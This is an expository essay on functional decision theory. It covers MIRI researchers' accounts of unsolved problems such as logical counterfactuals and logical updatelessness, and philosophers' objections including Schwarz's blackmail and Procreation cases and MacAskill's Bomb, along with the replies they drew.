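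A causal theorist can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act, but Levinstein and Soares cannot draw one from the lesion to the function's output, because a lesion does not change what a fixed function returns on a given input. They conclude that the original description, which gives every probability and payoff but not the graph, is underspecified for FDT, and they add details of their own. In their version, the lesion affects which of two built-in algorithms a person has, and each algorithm ignores FDT's advice with probability y. Shooting is then worth (1 − y)(0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y, so FDT recommends it whenever its advice has any chance of being followed. They acknowledge that adding different details can change the correct answer.

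## What MIRI's own researchers said was unsolved, 2017 to 2019

FDT's formula needs a graph that shows what would change if the agent's function returned a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to construct that graph. Other MIRI researchers were trying to build agents that could work out the consequences of their own choices. From 2017 they published accounts of the problems they ran into.

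### An agent that bets on its own behaviour

These attempts used a new theory of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and two colleagues, described an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The sentences can be about the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

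An algorithm of this kind, called a logical inductor, works like a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are fast programs with betting strategies. Every day a theorem prover adds to the stock of proved sentences, and the inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If the prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could detect, some trader could exploit it for unlimited profit, so in the long run the prices reflect such patterns. Traders can also buy bets that become void if a stated condition turns out false, and the prices of these conditional contracts give conditional probabilities.

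This suggests a simple decision procedure. On day n, the agent looks up its expected utility conditional on each action and takes the action with the higher value. The procedure uses EDT's formula with probabilities from a logical inductor. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) explained why this procedure fails and expected the same two obstacles to affect other approaches.

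### Actions the agent never takes

The first obstacle is a version of the five-and-ten problem without proofs. Suppose taking $5 has a utility of 0.5 and taking $10 has a utility of 1. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader spends it on conditional contracts that push the expected utility of taking the $5 to about 0.5 and of taking the $10 to about 0. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day, so the agent may never learn to take the $10.

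One reader suggested adding traders rich enough to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. But the dominant trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10, regardless of the probability the market assigns to that.

Garrabrant therefore considers making the agent explore. Whenever the inductor gives an action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that action. With this rule it settles on the $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. The obvious cost is that one exploratory act could be disastrous. Garrabrant thinks there is a deeper problem, which a second payoff rule brings out:

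payoff = amount taken + 100 × (the inductor's probability that the agent takes the $5)

This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that has the same information as the agent. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105, and one that reliably took the $10 would get about $10. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same whichever action the exploring agent takes. The $10 therefore comes out $5 ahead in every comparison, and the agent learns to take it and gets about $10.

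EDT recommends one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, but an agent that uses EDT's formula and learns from exploration makes the equivalent of the two-box choice. It also learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't foresee the agent's random defections, so those defections raise the agent's payoff. The agent then defects more and the opponent comes to expect it, but the agent never connects the opponent's change in behavior with its own.

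In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that idealised agents with unlimited power to find proofs avoid the five-and-ten error without forced exploration. On this view, the first obstacle comes from approximating the ideal theory, not from the theory itself. A reply agreed that ideas from provability could handle the simple example. However, logical inductors were meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and must generalise from experience.

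### A fact the agent already knows

The second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the agent's exploration. Suppose the agent knows a bit that the predictor doesn't know and considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. With an accurate predictor, two policies compare as follows.

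| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that acts on what it knows follows the worse policy. When the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so it takes the 10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what it would have done in the other case, which it can no longer affect, so it takes the 10 again.

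Garrabrant acknowledges that the problem looks contrived but thinks situations like it are common. A person who has no secret may still want to behave as someone with a secret would, so that their behaviour gives nothing away when they do have one, and Garrabrant says poker is all about this. The failure also violates reflective consistency, because before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5 when the bit is 0, and so to replace its own decision procedure.

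UDT was designed for cases like this. A Bayesian agent can go back to the probabilities it had before it learned the bit and choose the second policy. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor. A Bayesian prior already contains every possibility the agent might learn about, and learning only rules some of them out. A logical inductor starts out extremely ignorant and develops the structure of its beliefs over time, so its earliest beliefs are a poor basis for choosing a policy.

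### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

The difficulty is easiest to see if we replace Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because a certain distant digit of π is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay in the even case. You compute the digit and confirm that it is even.

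Let q be the probability you give to the digit being odd. A policy of paying is then worth

$10,000q − $100(1 − q)

which is above zero whenever q is more than 1/101, or about 1%. Before you do the computation, q is one half and paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Afterwards q is zero and paying loses $100.

An updateless agent can evaluate a coin toss from the moment before the toss, when either result was still possible. There is no such moment for the digit of π, which was always even. The probability of one half applies only before the agent computes the digit, so an agent that wants to be updateless about it has to decide how much of its mathematical knowledge to ignore. If it ignores too little, q falls below 1% and it refuses to pay. If it ignores too much, it may no longer know that 10,000 is more than 100, or be able to work out how Omega's prediction depends on its policy.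 An agent that ignored enough arithmetic might also pay if Omega had made the same offer about whether 7 + 5 is odd.

One proposal was to go back to an inductor that has seen no theorems, known as a universal inductor. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is dealing with, but it favours sequences that a short program can produce. A short program can print the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then differs needs a longer one. A powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits therefore predicts the later ones correctly without knowing any arithmetic, so it already has the knowledge it was supposed to lack.

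*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a partial fix, in which an early stage of a logical inductor chooses the policy and a later stage carries it out. This helps with Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can calculate the prediction, and then takes both boxes because the contents of the opaque box look fixed. The predictor can often foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An early stage of the inductor has not yet calculated the prediction, so it can treat the prediction as correlated with the policy and choose to take one box.

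Someone still has to decide how early the early stage should be. Abram Demski of MIRI described the trade-off in comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). A slowly growing function f(n) can set how long the agent thinks before fixing its policy for day n. The more slowly f grows, the more updateless the agent appears to be, but the longer the agent takes to become any good at choosing. Demski had no principle for picking the function.

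*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines whether solving the first obstacle would also solve the second. It assumes something nobody had, a trustworthy formal system for logical counterfactuals that can prove how an agent would have fared with a different strategy. It uses this system to build what it calls a somewhat plausible substitute for updatelessness.

### Handing control to a smarter successor

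In October 2017, Garrabrant called logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory and tried to explain why it is much harder than ordinary updatelessness. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) starts from the fact that UDT is exactly defined only in models where the agent already knows all of logic. Such an agent never becomes more capable than it is at the start, so it can write down a table that gives an action for every observation, and its later selves only have to look up what to do.

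A real agent also learns mathematics as it goes, so its later selves are smarter than the one that chooses the policy. The early agent cannot list the right response to every mathematical fact it might discover. It has to choose a complicated program to run in the future, and so hands control to something more capable that it does not understand. Garrabrant compares this to the problem people face in directing an AI more powerful than themselves. A reflectively consistent agent would need a single centre of control that is simple enough for the early agent to understand and that the later, more powerful agent would keep serving. Researchers worked on the problem for years, but Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, still thought a fully satisfactory solution was unlikely.

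### Embedded Agency

*Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), published that October as part of their survey of embedded agents, puts both obstacles in a wider setting. In standard theories, an agent chooses the action a that maximises some function f(a). A video game player has such a function, because the game takes in button presses and returns results. An agent that is part of its environment does not, because its action is one more fact about that environment. Demski and Garrabrant list logical counterfactuals, environments that contain copies or trustworthy predictions of the agent, and logical updatelessness among the major open problems.

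Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and that this control drops off sharply for approximate copies, but they have no account of how this would work. They also describe how a predictor can steer an agent by telling it what it will do. If the agent would fulfil any of several predictions on hearing them, the predictor can announce the one it prefers. If the agent always does the opposite of what it is told, the predictor cannot make an accurate announcement. The agent can defend itself by choosing well in advance how it will respond to each prediction, as UDT recommends.

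"Embedded Agency" calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but says it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A Bayesian agent whose prior contains all the possibilities meets this condition. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment and has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions.

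Demski later expanded the survey, as Bensinger and Demski announced in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*. In the expanded version, Demski and Garrabrant ask whether there are any correct counterfactuals. They allow that "maybe we *are* fooling ourselves", since people describe decision problems from outside, with the agent already separated from its world. They do not think this solves the problem, because intelligent agents in the real world do something when they make decisions, and calling counterfactuals an invention of the agent doesn't explain what that is.

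Commenters looked for a simpler solution. Gurkenglas, a LessWrong user, proposed that the agent keep an infinitesimal chance of taking each bill and treat its expected payoff as a linear function of the probability of taking the $10. The agent would then search for a proof of which linear function is correct. The spurious belief that the $10 is worth nothing would no longer make itself true, because an agent acting on it would expect slightly less than $5 but actually get slightly more on average.

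Garrabrant replied that a source of randomness that affects nothing else in the world amounts to a causal intervention, so an agent with one follows CDT. Garrabrant then added a twin with the same source code, and a rule that both get nothing if they choose differently. Since the twins must match, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, it may also be able to prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, the proof about the twin comes true. Gurkenglas answered that the twin would also have an infinitesimal chance of choosing the other option, so neither proof would hold. Garrabrant's point was that the proposal depends on someone having already separated the agent from its environment, and that they could separate them incorrectly.

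### Why MIRI worked on decision theory

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *Comment on decision theory* in 2018 that the institute studied decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were confusing, and the confusion pointed to gaps in the best current understanding of good reasoning. He rejected some readers' assumption that MIRI's aim was to program the right decision theory into an AI. He allowed that someone might build a probabilistic reasoner by trial and error without understanding probability theory, but said they could not predict which designs would work or find the root causes of failures.

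The comment also quotes Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper and describes the whole AI problem as finding an input that makes a certain function large. The function takes the AI's next action and returns how good the universe is if the AI takes it. Soares wanted a principled decision theory to pick the right version of that "if". On this account, he saw the choice of counterfactuals as a main reason for doing the research.

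Coordination is on Bensinger's list because agents that can reason about each other may settle on very bad arrangements. Two players with a minute each to think can simulate the same game between players with less time, and learn from the results as if they had played many rounds. Repeated play allows cooperation, but also much worse stable outcomes. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates 1% of the time as long as the other does the same, and otherwise always defects. With the payoffs used earlier for two copies, each gets an average of 1.01, compared with 2 under full cooperation. Neither can do better in the long run by changing strategy alone.

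### No formal theory that returns all the answers

Lukas Finnveden had read the FDT paper and was quite confident that FDT gave the right answers in its test cases, but explained in August 2019 why this was only a beginning. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT are each clusters of approaches whose several attempted formalisations may not agree. No formal theory yet gave the right answers to all the toy problems, and it was unclear how one that did would generalise.

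Finnveden was also unsure whether logical counterfactuals have a natural solution. An arbitrary one might not be good enough, because some formalisations require every agent to know that the others use similar enough algorithms. If the details are arbitrary, agents that developed separately have no reason to settle on the same ones. The toy cases mostly involve exact copies or predictors with known intentions, but two distant civilisations trying to cooperate without contact might have algorithms that are only somewhat alike, unequal positions, and many more options than cooperating or defecting.

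Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, thought the whole approach was confused because it takes the agent's model of the world as given, while realistic agents have to learn their models. If Newcomb's problem is repeated many times, an ordinary reinforcement learner ends up taking one box because the money is there when it does.

Kosoy handles repeated XOR blackmail with incomplete models, hypotheses that predict only part of what happens. Suppose termites come with probability p in each round and cost c. In one such model, p stays the same whatever the homeowner does, so a homeowner who refuses to pay is guaranteed an average loss of at most pc. In another, paying prevents termites. This model fits every observation, but it guarantees nothing better than a loss of c because it does not predict whether a letter will arrive. An agent that looks for the best guarantee therefore refuses to pay.

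This method does not solve counterfactual mugging, since an agent can't learn from experience what Omega would have done in a case that never occurred. Kosoy suggested letting agents make commitments in advance, but was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem. Demski agreed that decision theory should not be separated from learning, but worried that an agent would make stupid commitments before it knew enough. Demski thought the case for updatelessness was strong where the agent has a meaningful prior and weaker for mathematical facts, and saw no reason to abandon updatelessness altogether.

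### Whether this contradicts the 2017 paper

Much of this is compatible with what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They had already named the missing account of logical counterfactuals as an open problem, and Finnveden explicitly endorsed the paper's verdicts. Kosoy and Demski agreed that an agent should take both boxes in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the game is repeated, the predictor learns only from the agent's past choices, and the agent cares far more about the present round than about later ones. But the paper's verdict concerns a predictor that has an accurate model of the agent from the start. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a participant explains that the paper calls FDT "a decision theory" rather than a family of them because it was written for mainstream philosophers. If FDT is read as a family, it can be the right kind of theory even if nobody has an exact version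 of it.

Logical updatelessness is harder to treat as a missing detail. FDT's formula takes the agent's probability distribution P as an input, and P includes beliefs about mathematics. The formula excludes the agent's observations from P but doesn't specify which of the agent's calculations to exclude. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, the agent pays if P describes its beliefs before it calculates the digit and refuses if P describes its beliefs afterwards. FDT's verdict is therefore undetermined even with a perfect graph.

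The gap also weakens one of the paper's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares defended paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker partly by arguing that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act. Garrabrant's second obstacle shows that an agent using MIRI's best theory of logical uncertainty does not reliably act this way, and nobody at MIRI knew how to build one that did.

The researchers disagreed more plainly about what kind of difficulty counterfactuals present. Yudkowsky and Soares considered it technical, which assumes that there are right answers for a better formalism to capture, but Demski and Garrabrant were not sure that such answers exist.

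## Philosophers' objections to functional decision theory, 2018 to 2019

While MIRI's researchers were identifying what they could not yet formalise, two academic philosophers published criticisms of FDT. Both argued that the theory lacks definite content because it has no account of counterlogicals, and that some of its clearer recommendations are wrong.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, which had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought that it made a significant point but was unclear, neglected similar earlier theories and argued poorly for its main claims. He also thinks that FDT is false, but he did not count that against publication.

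### What the agent has to suppose

An agent following CDT considers what would happen if it chose A. On Schwarz's reading, an agent following FDT instead considers what would happen if FDT recommended A. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people who would pay. FDT favours refusing because, if FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would not have made the threat. But the agent would then have no threat to refuse, so FDT can judge an act by looking only at situations in which the agent does not perform it. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to stop describing FDT as a view about what would happen if the agent performed the act.

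Schwarz also asked why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible because some agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain it follows FDT and stays certain under every supposition. Schwarz guessed that they had a reason for this but did not find one in the paper.

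His alternative works well in Newcomb's problem. If the agent were the kind that takes one box, a predictor who examined it would have found that out, so the agent can suppose it is that kind without supposing that any mathematical fact is different. The alternative works less well for Yudkowsky and Soares's two distant calculators, because supposing that one is a different kind of machine leaves the other unchanged, whereas FDT's impossible supposition changes the output of both. An agent can therefore reach different decisions about cooperating with a distant copy, depending on which supposition it uses.

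Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, where they suppose, for instance, that there is a largest prime and accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT's supposition works the same way, everything is true under it. For example, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

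He also doubted that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. When the agent supposes that FDT returns a different output, it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, some of which entail that FDT does not return that output. An agent's probabilities are incoherent if it is certain of some axioms and also of something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives CDT's rule from conditions on rational preference, carries over to FDT, but the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

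Another question is how far the supposed change extends. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem, can it still assume that FDT returns B′ in the second? If it can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

William MacAskill (2019) raised the worry about coherence again in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which he wrote for LessWrong to help explain why academic decision theorists did not take FDT seriously. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, replied that logical inductors keep many of the virtues of probability without being certain of everything their beliefs entail. This answers the worry about coherence, but it doesn't specify what else the agent should change when it supposes a different output. Demski added that logical induction had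 so far produced only a conditional probability closer in spirit to EDT.

### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz argued that FDT gives wrong verdicts, using the example of a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who refuse. Schwarz called this advice insane because you already face the threat, and nothing you choose now can change that.

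A commenter pointed out that FDT would recommend paying if the demand were small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, for example, the break-even error rate is one in a million. Schwarz replied that he needed only one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He had already conceded that the example wasn't much of an objection, because neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

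Schwarz was less willing to concede that FDT agents do better. Among people who already face the blackmailer, those who pay do better. Among people looking into two transparent boxes, those who take both do better by $1,000, whatever they see. FDT agents do better only if one also counts which situations each kind of agent gets into. Schwarz agreed that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but the engineer could change the agent's goals instead of its decision theory, for example by making a CDT agent vengeful so that it refuses blackmail.

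An agent following CDT can also learn to care about its clone. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones serve 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 10. For a clone that cares equally about both prison sentences, the total is 10 years if it confesses, whatever the other does, and either 2 or 10 if it stays silent, so silence is never worse. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought such problems practically never arise.

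In his other case, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. To evaluate staying childless, FDT supposes that FDT itself recommends it. Your father would then quite possibly have stayed childless too, and you would not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells you to have children, and you have a much worse life than someone following CDT. Schwarz instead supposes that you are the kind of agent who stays childless, which need not change your father's choice.

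Commenters replied that the case was inconsistent, because a father in exactly the same position would need a father who had faced the same choice, and so on. Schwarz answered that he had said only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. He asked to see a proper application of FDT that gave a different verdict. That would require a graph showing how closely the two decisions are linked, which the description of the case does not include.

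### Bomb

MacAskill devised a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see that Left contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

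CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your function returned "Left", the simulation would have too, so the predictor would have left the box empty and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what each act will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result.

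| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| As a single choice, with the bomb in view | certain death | lose $100 |
| As a policy, before the prediction | death with probability 10⁻²⁴, otherwise no loss | lose $100, almost certainly |

Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. A policy of taking Left costs D × 10⁻²⁴ on average, so it costs less than taking Right unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D is $1,000,000, the two policies cost the same when the predictor is wrong once in 10,000 times.

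Demski defended choosing Left by pointing to the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, objecting to FDT because of the unlucky case is like objecting to a good bet because it lost. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that FDT does badly only if one judges it after conditioning on a highly improbable event.

Defenders also attacked Guaranteed Payoffs. It tells the rescued hitchhiker not to pay the driver, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected it. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gave another example. You bet on a fair coin toss with a good predictor. It owes you $2 if you call the toss correctly, and you owe it $1 if you don't. The predictor pays only if it expects that you would have paid if you had lost. Someone who pays after losing makes 50 cents a toss on average, while someone who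 obeys Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing and so never collects after winning.

One commenter thought a version of the Bomb argument works against UDT, at least as a theory for humans. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, UDT can recommend Left when the box is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, which agrees with common sense. If the simulation saw a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A selfish person would take Right, since the choice matters to them only if they are real. UDT cannot represent this selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

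Soares challenged the set-up of Bomb in comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill. He divided the problem into two games that you play with a single choice. In the first, which has a probability of two in a trillion trillion, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random, and everyone agrees that you should take Right. In the second, she predicts accurately. If you would take Left on seeing a bomb, she does not put one there, so your choice contradicts the problem's description. Soares held that an agent may reject a description that its own choice would make false.

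He described three games to show that the best choice overall need not be best in the game you are actually playing. A die roll selects one of the games, and you do not see the result.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 | $0 | $5 | $3.33 |
| Middle | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4.00 |
| High | $0 | $5 | $5 | $3.33 |

Middle is the best choice even though it is not the best in any of the three games. Soares also thought the description of Bomb was incomplete because it does not specify what the predictor does with someone who would take Left if there were a bomb and Right if there were not, making either prediction wrong.

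Said Achmiz, who argued against him in the same thread, thought the scenario was possible because the predictor is fallible and has made a mistake this time. He argued that you can see the bomb, unlike the die in Soares's example, so you know which game you are in. Soares replied that CDT and FDT evaluate counterfactuals in different but internally consistent ways, and that no argument would persuade an agent using one to adopt the other.

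In *Notes on Can you control the past* (2022), addressed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares denied that logical decision theorists pass up guaranteed payoffs. He said they disagree with causal theorists about what would happen if they acted otherwise. On their view, not paying the driver leads to death in the desert, so paying has the higher payoff. Carlsmith suggested that a critic could call this claim about the outcome of not paying false, and Soares accepted that as a valid counterargument.

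Bomb therefore refutes FDT only with a premise that FDT's defenders reject. But Soares's defence depends on the claim that if you took Left, there would be no bomb in the box, even though you can see one there. FDT's supporters had no general account of counterlogicals to justify that claim.

### A predictor who knows only your nationality

MacAskill's argument about indeterminacy applies even to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box because the prediction and the act depend on the same function. But the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance, which she can do without running your algorithm or representing it. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, she could look only at nationality. She could also rely on what you did in the past, or paint a box your favourite colour.

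FDT's recommendation when the predictor relies on nationality depends on how one reads subjunctive dependence. If nationality and choice are merely correlated, the link doesn't count and FDT recommends taking both boxes. It would then recommend the same in most versions of Newcomb's problem, since most ways of predicting people involve no simulation. MacAskill thought this removed much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. If the prediction does depend subjunctively on your decision, FDT may recommend taking one box. Nobody can tell which reading is right without an account of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares had called this an open problem, but MacAskill concluded that FDT was more a "promissory note" than a new theory.

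He also argued that the usual appeal to closest worlds does not solve this problem. The laws of physics rely on mathematics, so the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws, and perhaps no atoms. Or everything would be true there, as in Schwarz's objection. If the agent imagines such a world whenever it supposes that FDT gives a different output, it learns nothing about which box to take.

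Some defenders accepted that FDT takes both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* takes this position. The example gives it some support, because if the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and nobody else, a Scot gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. A commenter noted that even EDT may recommend both boxes here, because once you know you are English, taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there. MacAskill's example is stronger if you don't know which trait the predictor uses, since your choice is then evidence about whether you have it.

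Demski also suggested that FDT could take both boxes in such cases, but was less sure that there was no dependence. Suppose you are Scottish, and 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, which is part of the reason you take two boxes. If you had decided differently, those Scots might have too. Scots would then take one box more often, which might change the prediction, although 10% may not be enough.

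On this account, the answer depends on how many Scots reason as you do and how much evidence the predictor needs. According to the 2021 defence, the same case involves no subjunctive dependence. FDT's formula takes the graph as given, so it is compatible with both replies, which supports MacAskill's charge. Demski partly agreed, saying that FDT seemed to take two boxes more often than one would like, and treated fixing this as a requirement for a future account of counterlogicals.

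The objection is weaker when the predictor runs an exact simulation because, as Levinstein and Soares point out, exact copies vary together on any acceptable account. Their point covers the central examples in the FDT papers, but not predictors who use past behaviour, nationality or a rough impression of someone's character.

### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also objected that FDT draws sharp distinctions that don't exist in the world. Suppose a physical condition S, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent looks for S and puts the money in the box for people who have it. MacAskill expected a supporter of FDT to recommend taking one box here, although it seems arbitrary that adding an agent should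 matter. And if S itself were gradually made more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

The 2021 defence replied that FDT's recommendation depends on subjunctive dependence, not on whether an agent is involved, so FDT recommends taking both boxes even if someone checks for S. Demski and others replied that the recommendations of any theory that picks the best option can switch suddenly. If you always choose the cheaper of two hotels, a tiny change in price can change your choice. Similarly, a small change in the probability of one causal structure rather than another can reverse CDT's advice.

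The comparison with hotels works only if dependence comes in degrees. When the hotels' prices cross, they cost the same, so the choice hardly matters. Suppose that setting your function to "one box" raises the probability of the million by d. Taking one box is better if d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, if d is above 0.1%. If d rises smoothly as S becomes more like a predictor, the advice changes at the point where the options are equally good, and MacAskill's objection fails. But if subjunctive dependence is either present or absent, d jumps, and the value of taking one box can jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars after a trivial change to S. Yudkowsky and Soares did allow for weaker dependence when the predictor's model is imperfect, but they gave no general way to measure it.

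### When two machines compute the same function

Even when a predictor simulates you, it may be unclear whether the simulation runs the same algorithm as you. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when an ordinary calculator would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people in that country use the minus sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret them. FDT's advice would then also depend on an arbitrary choice.

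A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent relabelling turns one's outputs into the other's. Applying FDT doesn't require deciding whether they run the "same" algorithm. If the ordinary calculator had shown 7,337, the foreign one would have shown −7,337 on either interpretation. Likewise, you can consider what happens if you choose two boxes and a French-speaking simulation of you chooses *deux boîtes*.

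Relabelling deals with the minus sign but makes another of MacAskill's problems worse. If physical states can be matched to computational ones freely enough, a great many processes count as running a great many algorithms. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision algorithm, and under FDT you would then suppose that the economy changes along with your choice. Demski called this one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account, but thought that anthropic reasoning and any theory on which consciousness depends on computation also need facts about which computation is running. If so, philosophers have other reasons to look for an account of those facts, but nobody in the exchange supplied one.

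### Whether CDT and EDT need the same account

Demski accepted that the lack of an account of counterlogicals is a serious problem, and said it would seem damning if another approach could avoid it, but did not think any could. CDT also needs a graph, and Demski was unsure that causal structure is easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers.

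Demski also argued that physics is mathematics, so physical counterfactuals are also mathematical ones. Another commenter replied that a physical system has well-defined causal counterfactuals, because one can change its state at a given moment and work out what follows. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Schwarz had likewise denied that CDT requires anything impossible. He held that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine a situation in which your decision function returns "one box". On the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms, he argued, we never suppose that the function does one thing and you do another.

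The remaining part of Demski's argument concerns agents that can prove things about their own choices. EDT has to handle an agent that knows it will not take some action, and the five-and-ten problem shows how such knowledge can mislead the agent. Schwarz's answer for CDT works if the agent could have been governed by a different function. But if the agent is a fixed program that knows its own source code, supposing a different output contradicts something the program can prove. EDT and CDT may therefore need an account of counterlogicals for these agents, but it does not follow that they need one for a human facing Newcomb's problem.

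Demski also pointed to models in which FDT, or something close to it, can be defined exactly. In modal UDT, the possible worlds come from what the agent can prove, so even a deterministic agent has a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. Another model treats a decision problem as a game tree with one player and chance events. The player sometimes cannot tell two points in the tree apart and must act the same way at both. UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the tree's probabilities, even if that policy requires an action with a bad outcome at a point the player rarely reaches.

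Demski's standard, which judges acts by prior probabilities, gives a clear meaning to the claim that FDT "gets the most utility", which Schwarz and MacAskill had both criticised. Schwarz had noted that causal theorists can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the payoff depends on what is already in the box. MacAskill objected to the use of prior probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thought Demski's standard would still have you choose avocado. Demski replied that a policy can respond to what you learn, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" has the highest expected value from the start.

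The game tree is exact because whoever draws it has already answered the disputed question. To put Bomb into a tree, the modeller treats the simulation and the real choice as points that the player cannot tell apart. For the predictor who looks at nationality, the modeller must decide whether any part of the prediction depends on the player's policy, and the model does not determine the answer. Demski acknowledged that the model leaves out logical uncertainty and games with several players. Demski also described FDT as an umbrella term that Yudkowsky and Soares had left vague partly by design. This explains the gap, but it also means that an exact version of FDT does not make the 2017 formula exact.

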